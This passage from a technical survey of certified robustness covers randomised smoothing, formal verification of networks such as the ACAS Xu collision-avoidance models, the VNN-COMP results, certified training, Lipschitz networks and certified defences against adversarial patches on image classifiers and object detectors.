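The advantage disappears at larger radii, and at a radius of 3.0, DRT is about ten points ahead. Carlini and colleagues sampled only 10,000 noisy copies per image, which lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ and may account for part of the gap. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found the opposite pattern on the much simpler MNIST digits, where methods without a denoiser lost certified accuracy faster as the radius grew.

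### Noise and clean accuracy

Adding more noise lowers the share of votes that the top class needs for a given certified radius, but it also hides the details that separate similar classes. For a radius of 1.0, the top class needs 99.997% of the votes when the noise level σ is 0.25, 97.7% when it is 0.5 and 84.1% when it is 1.0. The accuracy of Carlini and colleagues' classifier fell from 88.6% without noise to 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% at those three levels.

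Better denoisers are one way to address this problem. Another is to choose the noise level separately for each image, since some objects remain recognisable under much more noise than others. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) gives an example of one image with certified radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and another with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Of these three levels, only 0.5 gives the first image a certificate, while the choice makes little difference to the second.

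An attacker who changes the image might also change the noise level chosen for it. The original proof would then fail, because it requires the two noise distributions it compares to have the same width. Sun and colleagues proved that the certificate remains valid if the same noise level is chosen for every image in the certified region. All those images are then classified by the same fixed-noise classifier, to which the original proof applies.

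Sun and colleagues' method, dual smoothing, uses a second smoothed classifier to choose the noise level and certifies that choice too. If the choice is certified to a radius of 0.8 and the class to 1.2, the final radius is 0.8, the smaller of the two. The chances of error add up, so they allow each stage a 0.05% chance of error, half the usual 0.1%.

They compared dual smoothing with two fixed noise levels and with Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise by image. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent. Each row here is one complete system, used at every radius.

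| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At radii from 0.5 to 1.5, the simpler model with σ fixed at 0.5 does better than both dual smoothing and Multiscale, even though its classifier was not fine-tuned and dual smoothing's was. Sun and colleagues emphasise that dual smoothing beats Multiscale at these radii. The fixed model scores zero at 2.0, largely because sampling 10,000 copies at that noise level limits the certified radius to 1.6. On ImageNet, dual smoothing is worth using only if the defender wants some certificates at 2.0 without giving up too many at smaller radii.

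Another approach, from *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025), trains a network to choose the amount of noise for each pixel, so that important details can receive less. This stretches the certified region, allowing larger changes to the pixels with more noise. The pixel with the least noise sets the radius of the largest ball that fits inside this region.

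Lin, Mazumder and colleagues report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) that this method certified 58.9% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5 and 50.1% at 1.0, compared with 45.4% and 34.6% for ordinary smoothing at the same overall noise level. It is unclear how much of that gain is real, because a stretched region has no single radius, so the result depends on how one measures the region.

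Neither of these 2025 methods matches the 71.1% and 54.3% that Carlini and colleagues reported at those radii in 2022. The comparison is rough because the networks and noise levels differ.

### The cost of many model runs

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a single graphics card. With a large diffusion model, Carlini and colleagues put the time to denoise and classify one image at 1.5 seconds, so 10,000 noisy copies would take about four hours. Dual smoothing takes about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing, averaging 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1.

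Prediction takes much less computation than certification. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was right 65% of the time. Certifying a smaller radius also takes little computation, because the maximum radius grows slowly with the number of samples. A thousand unanimous votes can certify a radius of about 2.5σ, nearly two-thirds of the radius possible with 100,000.

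Lin and colleagues timed several faster methods against ordinary smoothing, which took 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on their hardware. A 2024 method based on better confidence bounds took 24.9 seconds and certified almost exactly the same share of images. Another 2024 method, which trains a second model to predict the vote counts, took 6.2 seconds. According to Lin and colleagues, this method has no formal guarantee, and preparing its training data took 180 to 190 hours.

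The paper's own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, took 10.8 seconds. It runs the network on the original image and uses derivatives to estimate how noise would spread the class scores. It then fits a simple distribution over the class probabilities and draws 100,000 samples from it, which is much faster than running the network 100,000 times. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, the method reduced the time for a small CIFAR-10 network from 690.9 seconds to 1.4.

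The results are doubtful as certificates. The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the fitted distribution, while the guarantee of Cohen and colleagues requires a bound on the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that their last approximation becomes accurate as the class scores vary less under noise, but the proof contains a constant they do not calculate, and their algorithm does not account for the remaining error. The estimate also treats the network as linear around the image, which is reasonable for small changes but not for noise with a σ of 0.5.

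For an ImageNet network trained without noise, Lin and colleagues' fast method predicted that the correct class would win a majority of noisy votes on 67.0% of images. When they ran ordinary smoothing on a network trained without noise, sampling confirmed such a majority on only 0.4%. If both figures describe the same network, its actual votes do not support most of the fast certificates. The method's reported certified accuracy of 58.2% at a radius of 0.5 is therefore not comparable with the other certified accuracy figures.

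### Shrinking ℓ∞ certificates

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball, while most work on adversarial training uses an ℓ∞ budget. An attacker who changes each of an image's d values by ε makes a change with an ℓ2 norm of ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore certifies an ℓ∞ budget of only R/√d, the figure that Hong and colleagues give. For a fixed R, this budget shrinks as images get larger.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is 388, so the 71.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 corresponds to an ℓ∞ budget of about a third of 1/255. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would need an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, which requires a σ of at least 1.6 with 100,000 samples. Clean accuracy is already down to 60% at a σ of 1.0. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so the usual budget of 8/255 needs an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. However, Sun and colleagues' fixed-noise model with a σ of 1.0 certified only 7.3% of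 images at a radius of 1.75. The best adversarially trained models have about 75% robust accuracy at 8/255, though without a proof.

A better analysis of the same votes cannot remove the factor of √d. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change to the input longer than R, there is a base classifier that matches the observed vote shares but whose smoothed version changes its answer. If the ℓ∞ budget is larger than R/√d, changing every value by the full budget produces a change longer than R, so the vote shares alone cannot rule out a successful attack.

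Changing the type of noise does not easily solve this problem. In 2020, Blum and colleagues argued that smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images at all, and two of the formulas that Hong and colleagues list illustrate the difficulty. With noise drawn uniformly from a cube, the certified ℓ∞ budget shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/d, faster than with Gaussian noise. The formula for another distribution does not contain d, but when its scale parameter is held fixed, the typical noise on each pixel grows in proportion to d and soon obscures the image.

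Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images tolerate more noise. When a 56 × 56 picture is enlarged to 224 × 224, averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels reduces the noise by a factor of four, so the larger picture can take four times as much noise and remain equally recognisable. The certified ℓ2 radius is then four times as large, but so is √d, so the ℓ∞ budget stays the same. Extra resolution therefore need not make the ℓ∞ certificate worse if the added pixels repeat what their neighbours show, but it doesn't enlarge the already very small budget. Methods that prove robustness from the network's weights can target ℓ∞ budgets directly, though they scale poorly to large models.

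The √d penalty matters much less when an attacker controls only a few inputs. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certified language models that classify network traffic records. It added noise only to the 14 to 27 features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers, so √d was between 3.7 and 5.2. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on the scaled features therefore requires an ℓ2 radius of at most 0.26. On two of the three datasets, 55–100% of test records were classified correctly and certified at the required radius.

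Li had to run a language model for every noisy copy, so he used only 200 per record, which limits the radius to about 1.8σ. On the third dataset, certified accuracy was at most 24%. After he trained the models on more noisy copies of each record, it rose to 76% for one and 69% for the other. The certificates do not cover features that an attacker can influence only indirectly, such as the average timing of a whole exchange.

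## Formal verification: from aircraft collision-avoidance networks to image classifiers

Randomised smoothing needs only a network's outputs on noisy copies of an input, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Formal verification works from the network's weights instead. A verifier takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a property the outputs should have. It tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region or to find a counterexample. Before 2017, dedicated tools could do this only for very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

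### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified flight hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver of the same name and used it to check this early prototype.

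Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A separate network handles each combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft are at the same height. Each network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

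Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the inputs are continuous, so simulations cannot cover them all. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down ten properties and used Reluplex to search for inputs that violated them. One property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is flying towards the aircraft from 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. Reluplex proved this property for all 42 networks tested, in a total of just under eight hours.

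Katz and colleagues tested 171 combinations of network and property, covering ten properties. Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. Of the 36 refutations, 35 concerned a single property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues judged these failures acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The property was therefore a poor description of what the system should do. The remaining refutation revealed a real fault. When the aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was "weak left", the network should advise either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

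The hidden neurons make the problem hard for any such solver. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If the signs of all 300 sums were known, the network would reduce to a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could settle the question. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying them all at the start. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to differ from the ReLU of its input, repairs the mismatch, and considers the two signs separately only for neurons that have needed five repairs. Considering both signs for about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine the signs of all the others. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so any solver is likely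 to be very slow on some networks.

The Reluplex paper tested adversarial robustness around five inputs to one of the networks. For one of these inputs, Reluplex took six seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any of its five numbers would alter the advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. For another input, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 and proved that there was none within 0.025.

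These proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. They do not show that an aircraft following the advice over time avoids a collision, because that also depends on how both aircraft move. Sasaki and colleagues make this distinction in the 2026 report on ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify complete control systems. Most neural-network verification, including everything below, deals with a network on its own.

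### Interval bounds, linear bounds and branch-and-bound

For a classifier, the property to prove is that the correct class keeps the highest score. The verifier subtracts a rival class's score from the correct class's score and seeks the minimum of this difference within the perturbation budget. The exact minimum is hard to find, but a lower bound above zero is enough. If the bound is positive for every rival, the image has a certificate.

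A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to compare the main ways of computing such a bound. Both neurons compute ReLU(x), and the output is

y = a − 0.5·b, where a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x) and x lies between −1 and 1.

When x is negative, both neurons output 0, so y is 0. When x is positive, y is 0.5x. The true minimum of y is therefore 0.

Interval bounds record only the lowest and highest value of each neuron, so they ignore any connection between neurons. Here a and b both lie between 0 and 1, so the lower bound on y is 0 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Reaching it would require a to be 0 while b is 1, which is impossible because the two are always equal. However, interval bounds are fast to compute, taking only about as much work as running the network twice.

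Linear bounds keep part of the connection by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines in x. CROWN, a method from 2018, does this for whole networks. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2 and never falls below the line αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. The lower bound on y uses the lower line for a and the upper line for b, because b counts negatively:

y ≥ αx − 0.5 × (x + 1)/2 = (α − 0.25)x − 0.25

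With α = 0, the right-hand side is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −0.5, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.25, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.25. No other choice of straight lines gives a tighter bound. In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output, making these replacements layer by layer until it has a linear function of the input. That function is easy to minimise, because the verifier can set each input value separately to whichever end of its range gives the lower total.

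The verifier can close the remaining gap by splitting the input range at x = 0. If x is between −1 and 0, both neurons output 0, so y is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, both output x, so y is 0.5x, which is never negative. The lower bound is therefore 0 in both halves, which is the true minimum. Splitting helps interval bounds much less, because a and b still range from 0 to 1 when x is between 0 and 1, so the bound there is still −0.5.

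Branch-and-bound repeats this on a larger scale:

1. Compute a lower bound for the whole region. If it is above zero, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, use an attack such as PGD to look for a counterexample. If the attack finds one, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the question, split the region in two and compute a bound for each part.
4. Discard the parts whose bound is above zero and keep splitting the rest until none are left, an attack succeeds or time runs out.

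Verifiers can split the range of an input, which works well for ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each one would produce 2³⁰⁷² parts. For images, verifiers therefore usually split on whether a neuron's sum is positive or negative. In the example, one split fixed the sign of both neurons' sums. In a real network, a split fixes the sign of one sum and may narrow the range of some later ones, so the number of parts can double with every split.

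### The 2025 verification competition

Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, which fewer teams had voted to include. A tool earned 10 points for proving a true property or finding a valid counterexample, scored zero for failing to answer, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

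The winner was α,β-CROWN. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that it also came first in 2024. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds and gradient ascent to find the best slopes, the α of the example. The β part builds the decisions made in earlier splits into the bounds. Kaulen and colleagues note that the best tools are all converging on this combination of linear bounds and branch-and-bound.

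The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on ACAS Xu and four sets of image classifiers. TinyImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Weights | Input values | Proved | Refuted | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
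| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

The unsolved cases are mostly likely to be time-outs, but the published totals combine them with errors and answers of "unknown".

ACAS Xu has become an easy benchmark for verification tools. The competition used the ten properties from 2017, now testing the first four on all 45 networks, and allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 cases. Three tools solved every case, whereas Reluplex had needed more than four and a half days for one property.

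The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. The small transformers have about a fiftieth as many weights as the TinyImageNet network, yet α,β-CROWN left three times as many of their cases unsolved. Transformers contain operations such as multiplication between neurons and softmax, which are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but its benchmark has only 18 cases, and some of them allow changes to a single pixel. When few pixels can change, many neurons keep the same sign for every allowed input, so the verifier doesn't need to split them.

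None of these percentages is a certified accuracy. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the benchmark organisers removed images that plain CROWN could already verify, so the remaining images are harder than average. For the transformers, they also removed most images on which PGD had found an adversarial example, which explains why α,β-CROWN refuted none. But training with CROWN's bounds had made the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably have given worse results. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed all three benchmarks, so the benchmarks may suit its methods.

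The seventh competition was scheduled for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

### Wrong answers

Several tools in the 2025 competition claimed to have proved properties that were false. These mistakes were hard to count because the same counterexample sometimes violated a property on one computer but not on another, so Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property on the organisers' machine. Under the tolerant rule, it also counted if it missed by no more than 0.000001. The table gives the number of incorrect results on the regular benchmarks, including claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

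| Tool | Strict rule | Tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox looks for violations by sampling and, when it finds none, reports that the property holds without proving it. Its mistakes are therefore not evidence against verification methods that use bounds.

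The strict rule missed some errors. The SoundnessBench benchmark consists of 50 false properties whose counterexamples are designed to be hard for PGD to find. NeuralSAT reported proofs of 12 of them and CORA of 18, and the strict rule awarded points for all 30. On CIFAR-100, it credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 refutations across only 200 cases, so the two tools must have contradicted each other at least 19 times. NNV came first on that benchmark under the strict rule and last under the tolerant one. Its errors may come from a method it has for large networks, which offers only probabilistic guarantees.

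Conversely, the tolerant rule can count a property as violated when it holds, for example when the correct class is still ahead by 0.0000005. PyRAT's two errors may be of this kind.

A tool with no recorded errors may still have made some. In most cases, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is discovered only if another tool finds a counterexample. No other tool has found a counterexample to any of the 1,493 properties that α,β-CROWN proved on the regular benchmarks, but no one has checked the proofs themselves.

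### Floating-point arithmetic

Many verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing. The sum 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, but to 1 if it cancels the two large numbers first. Different processors add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so a counterexample can work on one machine and fail on another.

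Rounding can invalidate a proof in two ways. The verifier's own calculations may be slightly off, so that it reports a lower bound of 0.0000001 when the correct bound is below zero. Or the bound may be right for the ideal network but not for the rounded version that actually runs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can search for such cases, and found adversarial images within perturbation budgets that a verifier had certified as safe.

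The ACAS Xu proofs have this weakness too. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers. Reluplex measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 0.000001. Most runs needed at most two rebuilds, but Katz and colleagues say these checks do not guarantee correct results.

Errors can also come from external software that a verifier relies on. Marabou, a later verifier from some of the same researchers, gave unsound results on the transformer benchmark in 2024. Brix and colleagues trace the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser that Marabou relied on, which reported that no solution existed in cases where counterexamples were expected.

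A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding loosens the bounds but never makes them wrong. PyRAT's developers say that it keeps its bounds valid under floating-point arithmetic. A verifier can also write out its proof for a separate, much simpler program to check with exact arithmetic, as Katz and colleagues suggested in 2017. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually. If the proof covers only the network in exact arithmetic, the verifier must also allow for rounding in the network itself, for example by requiring the correct class's score to exceed every other by more than the largest possible rounding error on any hardware that will run it.

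### Certified training

Verifiers do badly on most networks because ordinary training does nothing to keep the bounds tight. Certified training includes the bounds in the loss. In the simplest version, which Gowal and colleagues developed in 2018, each training step computes interval bounds on the class scores for all inputs within the perturbation budget. It then calculates the loss as if the correct class had its lowest possible score and every other class its highest.

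Suppose a network gives a picture of a cat scores of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.2 for "dog", so the cross-entropy loss is 0.37. PGD finds a change to the picture that brings the scores to 1.6 and 1.5, which raises the loss to 0.64. Interval bounds show that the "cat" score can't fall below 1.0 and the "dog" score can't rise above 2.0, so the loss can't exceed 1.31. The worst-case loss is therefore between 0.64 and 1.31. Adversarial training lowers the loss that PGD finds, though a stronger attack may exist, while certified training lowers the upper bound, which may be higher than the loss any real attack can cause.

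In the two-neuron example, y is never negative, but interval training would treat it as if it could fall to −0.5. Training can improve the interval bound by weakening the second neuron's contribution, even though that neuron does no harm. Networks routinely use neurons that partly cancel each other, and interval training discourages this. The resulting networks are easy to verify but classify fewer unaltered images correctly.

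Later hybrids aim for a loss between the two extremes. One approach computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example, not for the whole budget. Another takes a weighted average of the adversarial loss and the interval loss. With equal weights, the loss in the cat example would be 0.98. One of the two small transformers in the 2025 competition was trained this way, with a weight of only 0.01 on the interval loss. A hybrid loss can be smaller than the true worst case, but this does not affect the certificates, because a verifier such as α,β-CROWN computes those separately after training.

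On CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, the hybrids have helped little. Gowal and colleagues certified about 32% of test images. De Palma and colleagues certified 35.4% using a weighted average in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), and their clean accuracy was 53.4%. The hybrids help much more at smaller budgets, where the interval loss need not dominate training.

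### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Another approach is to design a network whose scores can change only slightly when the input changes slightly. A function has a Lipschitz constant of L if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than L times that amount. If every class score has a constant of 1 and the top score leads by 0.8, an attacker must change the input by at least 0.4 to close the gap, because a smaller change would lower the top score and raise another by less than 0.4 each. Computing the certificate takes only one run of the network, without noise samples or splitting.

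The constant depends on the norm. In the cat-and-dog model with 1,000 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every input by ε can shift the total by 10ε, so its constant is 10 under ℓ∞. A total of 0.2 is therefore safe against any ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.02, or about 5/255. This limit is exact because the model is linear. For a deep network, the simplest method multiplies the constants of the layers, which can give a number too large to be useful. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024, even if the network's output never changes nearly that fast. Designers therefore build every layer to have a constant of 1.

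Many of these networks limit changes under ℓ2, and converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ shrinks the certified radius by a factor of √d, as in smoothing. ℓ∞-distance networks avoid the conversion. Each neuron computes the largest difference between any of its inputs and a corresponding stored value, instead of a weighted sum. If no input changes by more than ε, that largest difference cannot change by more than ε. The same holds for each later layer, and so for the whole network. An image has a certificate at 8/255 if its top score exceeds every other score by more than 16/255.

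In *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2022), Bohang Zhang and colleagues used a better training loss to raise these networks' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 33.3% to 40.1% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In 2024, Altstidl and colleagues reached just under 42% by adding generated images to the training data, which had also helped adversarial training. Smoothing certifies far fewer images at this budget.

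The best adversarially trained networks have about 75% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget, about 33 points above the best of these certified results. The two figures describe different networks, so together they don't give upper and lower bounds on any one model's robustness.

Much of the difference comes from clean accuracy. Bohang Zhang and colleagues' network classifies only about 54% of unaltered images correctly, so its certified accuracy cannot exceed that figure. It certifies about 74% of the images it gets right. Wu and colleagues' transformer classifies 95.8% of unaltered images correctly and withstands AutoAttack on about 78% of those. The comparison somewhat overstates the certified network's relative robustness, because the images that a weak classifier gets right tend to be the easy ones. Even so, it suggests that certified networks lag mainly because the constraints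 that make their robustness provable also make them poor at recognising objects.

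## Adversarial patches and the defences of object detectors

In the patch threat model, the attacker picks a region of limited size, anywhere in the image, and fills it with any pattern. In the strictest version, the attacker also has full knowledge of the model and its defence. The threat model represents someone who puts a printed pattern in front of a camera. This person can change only the pixels that show the pattern, but can give them almost any colour, whereas norm budgets describe an attacker who can change every pixel slightly.

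A square patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 ImageNet image is about 32 pixels wide. Turning that square from black to white changes the image by 1 in ℓ∞ norm and 55 in ℓ2 norm. Both are far larger than the usual budgets, so robustness within those budgets does not guarantee robustness to patches.

An attacker can also reuse a patch. PGD normally computes a new change for each image, but Brown and colleagues, who introduced the patch attack in 2017, optimised a single pattern to work across many images. However, people can usually see the patch.

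Much of the work on printed patches concerns object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and give it a class and a confidence score. A patch can make a detector miss a real object or detect one that is not there.

### APRICOT

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, released what they believe was the first public dataset of printed patches photographed in ordinary surroundings. The patches make detectors report objects that are not there. The researchers made 60 patches, one square and one round for each combination of three detectors and ten classes, such as person, bottle and suitcase. To make the patches work from different viewpoints, they used expectation over transformation, optimising each pattern over random backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations.

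The patches were printed 10 inches wide on matte card. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone photos of them in public places, indoors and outdoors, in the summer of 2019. The patch typically fills about 2% of the picture.

An attack counted as successful if the detector reported, with a confidence above 0.30, an object that overlapped the patch and was no more than twice the patch's size. The table gives success rates for patches tested on the detector they were designed to fool, first when pasted into digital images and then when printed and photographed.

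| Detector | Intended class, digital | Intended class, printed | Any class, digital | Any class, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing probably explains only part of the drop, because the printed patches also took up less of the image. The digital patches filled 5–25% of the image, while about 94% of the printed ones filled less than 10%. Among patches that filled less than 10%, Faster R-CNN reported the intended class for 7% of the digital patches and 15% of the printed ones. In that size range, success with any class still fell from 80% for digital patches to 41% for printed ones, although the printed patches were probably still smaller on average.

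Some of the successes with any class may have little to do with the attack. Detectors often reported square patches as kites or televisions and round ones as doughnuts or umbrellas, so they may have been responding to a brightly coloured shape. The dataset has no photographs of harmless patterns, which would have shown how often that happens.

A patch's success sometimes depended more on which detector it was used against than on whether it was designed for that detector. Printed patches designed for SSD fooled Faster R-CNN in 39% of photos but SSD itself in only 20%.

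### PatchCleanser's double masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) tries to cover an adversarial patch without knowing where it is. It masks the image at many positions, then uses a second round of masks to decide which of the classifier's answers to trust. The method works with any image classifier and produces a certificate of robustness.

Suppose the defender expects a patch of at most 32 × 32 pixels. PatchCleanser then uses 36 square masks, each 64 pixels wide, arranged in six overlapping rows of six. Neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart. A patch that extends beyond one mask therefore fits under a neighbouring one, and at least one of the 36 masks covers any allowed patch completely. The defence then works as follows:

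1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 masked images. If all the answers agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, find the most common class and list the masks that gave a different one.
3. Take one of these dissenting masks, keep it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all 36 new answers match the dissenting one, return it. If not, move on to the next dissenting mask.
4. If no dissenting answer passes this check, return the most common class from the first round.

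For example, a patch might make a classifier label a dog as a cat. Most masks miss the patch, so "cat" is the most common answer. A mask that covers the patch gives "dog", and adding any second mask does not change that, so PatchCleanser returns "dog". Another mask might cover half of the patch and give "fox". One of the second masks then covers the whole patch and gives "dog", so PatchCleanser rejects "fox".

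The certificate requires the classifier to give the correct class on the original image under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. A tester can check this before any attack. If an attacker then adds a patch, any mask that covers it leaves only original pixels visible, so the classifier still gives the correct class.

PatchCleanser therefore cannot return a wrong class at any step. The first-round answers cannot all be wrong, because at least one mask covers the patch. A wrong answer cannot pass the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and gives the correct class. If the most common first-round class is wrong, the mask covering the patch gives a dissenting answer that is correct. That answer stays correct under every second mask, so it passes the second round and PatchCleanser returns it instead of the most common class.

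Certifying an image takes 666 runs of the classifier, one for each of the 36 single masks and 630 pairs of different masks. Randomised smoothing needs far more runs, and its certificates involve sampling error, which this one does not. An ordinary PatchCleanser prediction takes 36 runs if every mask gives the same label, plus 36 for each mask it checks whose label differs from the majority. With a vision transformer, prediction averaged 0.67 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card.

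The table gives that model's ImageNet results for a single square patch.

| Patch size, share of image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% (64 × 64 pixels) | over 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% (112 × 112 pixels) | over 80% | 20.5% |

The transformer's clean accuracy is 84.8% without the defence, so PatchCleanser lowers it by about one point when defending against small patches. The best earlier method certified 26.0% of images against a patch covering 2% of the image, with a clean accuracy of 54.6%. It used networks whose features each depend on a small area of the image, which limits the patch's influence but also makes objects harder to recognise. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls as patches grow because the masks must grow too. For a patch of 112 × 112 pixels, each mask hides about a third of the image,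 and a certificate requires correct predictions when two masks are applied.

The results assume one square patch no larger than the defender expects. Expecting too large a patch lowers certified accuracy gradually, but a patch larger than expected has no guarantee. Xiang and colleagues tested weaker assumptions on 500 ImageNet images:

- If the patch can be any rectangle covering 1% of the image, certified accuracy is 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square.
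- If there can be two 1% squares, it is 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one 2% square.

Extra patches also increase the number of runs. Certifying against two patches means checking every combination of up to four masks, which would be about 67,000 combinations with 36 mask positions. Scattered changes are even harder to cover. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) fooled PatchGuard, an earlier certified defence, by changing scattered pixels that made up as little as 1% of an image.

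Like any certified accuracy, these figures come from labelled test images. They do not guarantee correct detection in a particular camera picture, which may already contain a patch.

PatchCleanser also assigns only one class to each image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends its double masking to images with several labels, and still calls PatchCleanser the best certified patch defence for single-label classifiers. A detector must also locate each object, so it needs other defences.

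### Detectors that find and remove patches

Many defences for detectors search an image for a patch, hide it and run the detector on the rest. They offer no guarantee, because they may miss the patch or hide something else. Braunegg and colleagues trained one detector to recognise both patches and ordinary objects, on digital images with patches pasted in. It also found the printed patches in the APRICOT dataset, with an average precision (AP) of 0.943 out of 1. AP is high when a detector finds most of its targets and reports few false ones. Training on squares and circles of random noise instead gave almost the same score, 0.936, so shape, colour and texture were enough to identify the patches. The researchers expected that an attacker with access to this detector could design patches that evade it.

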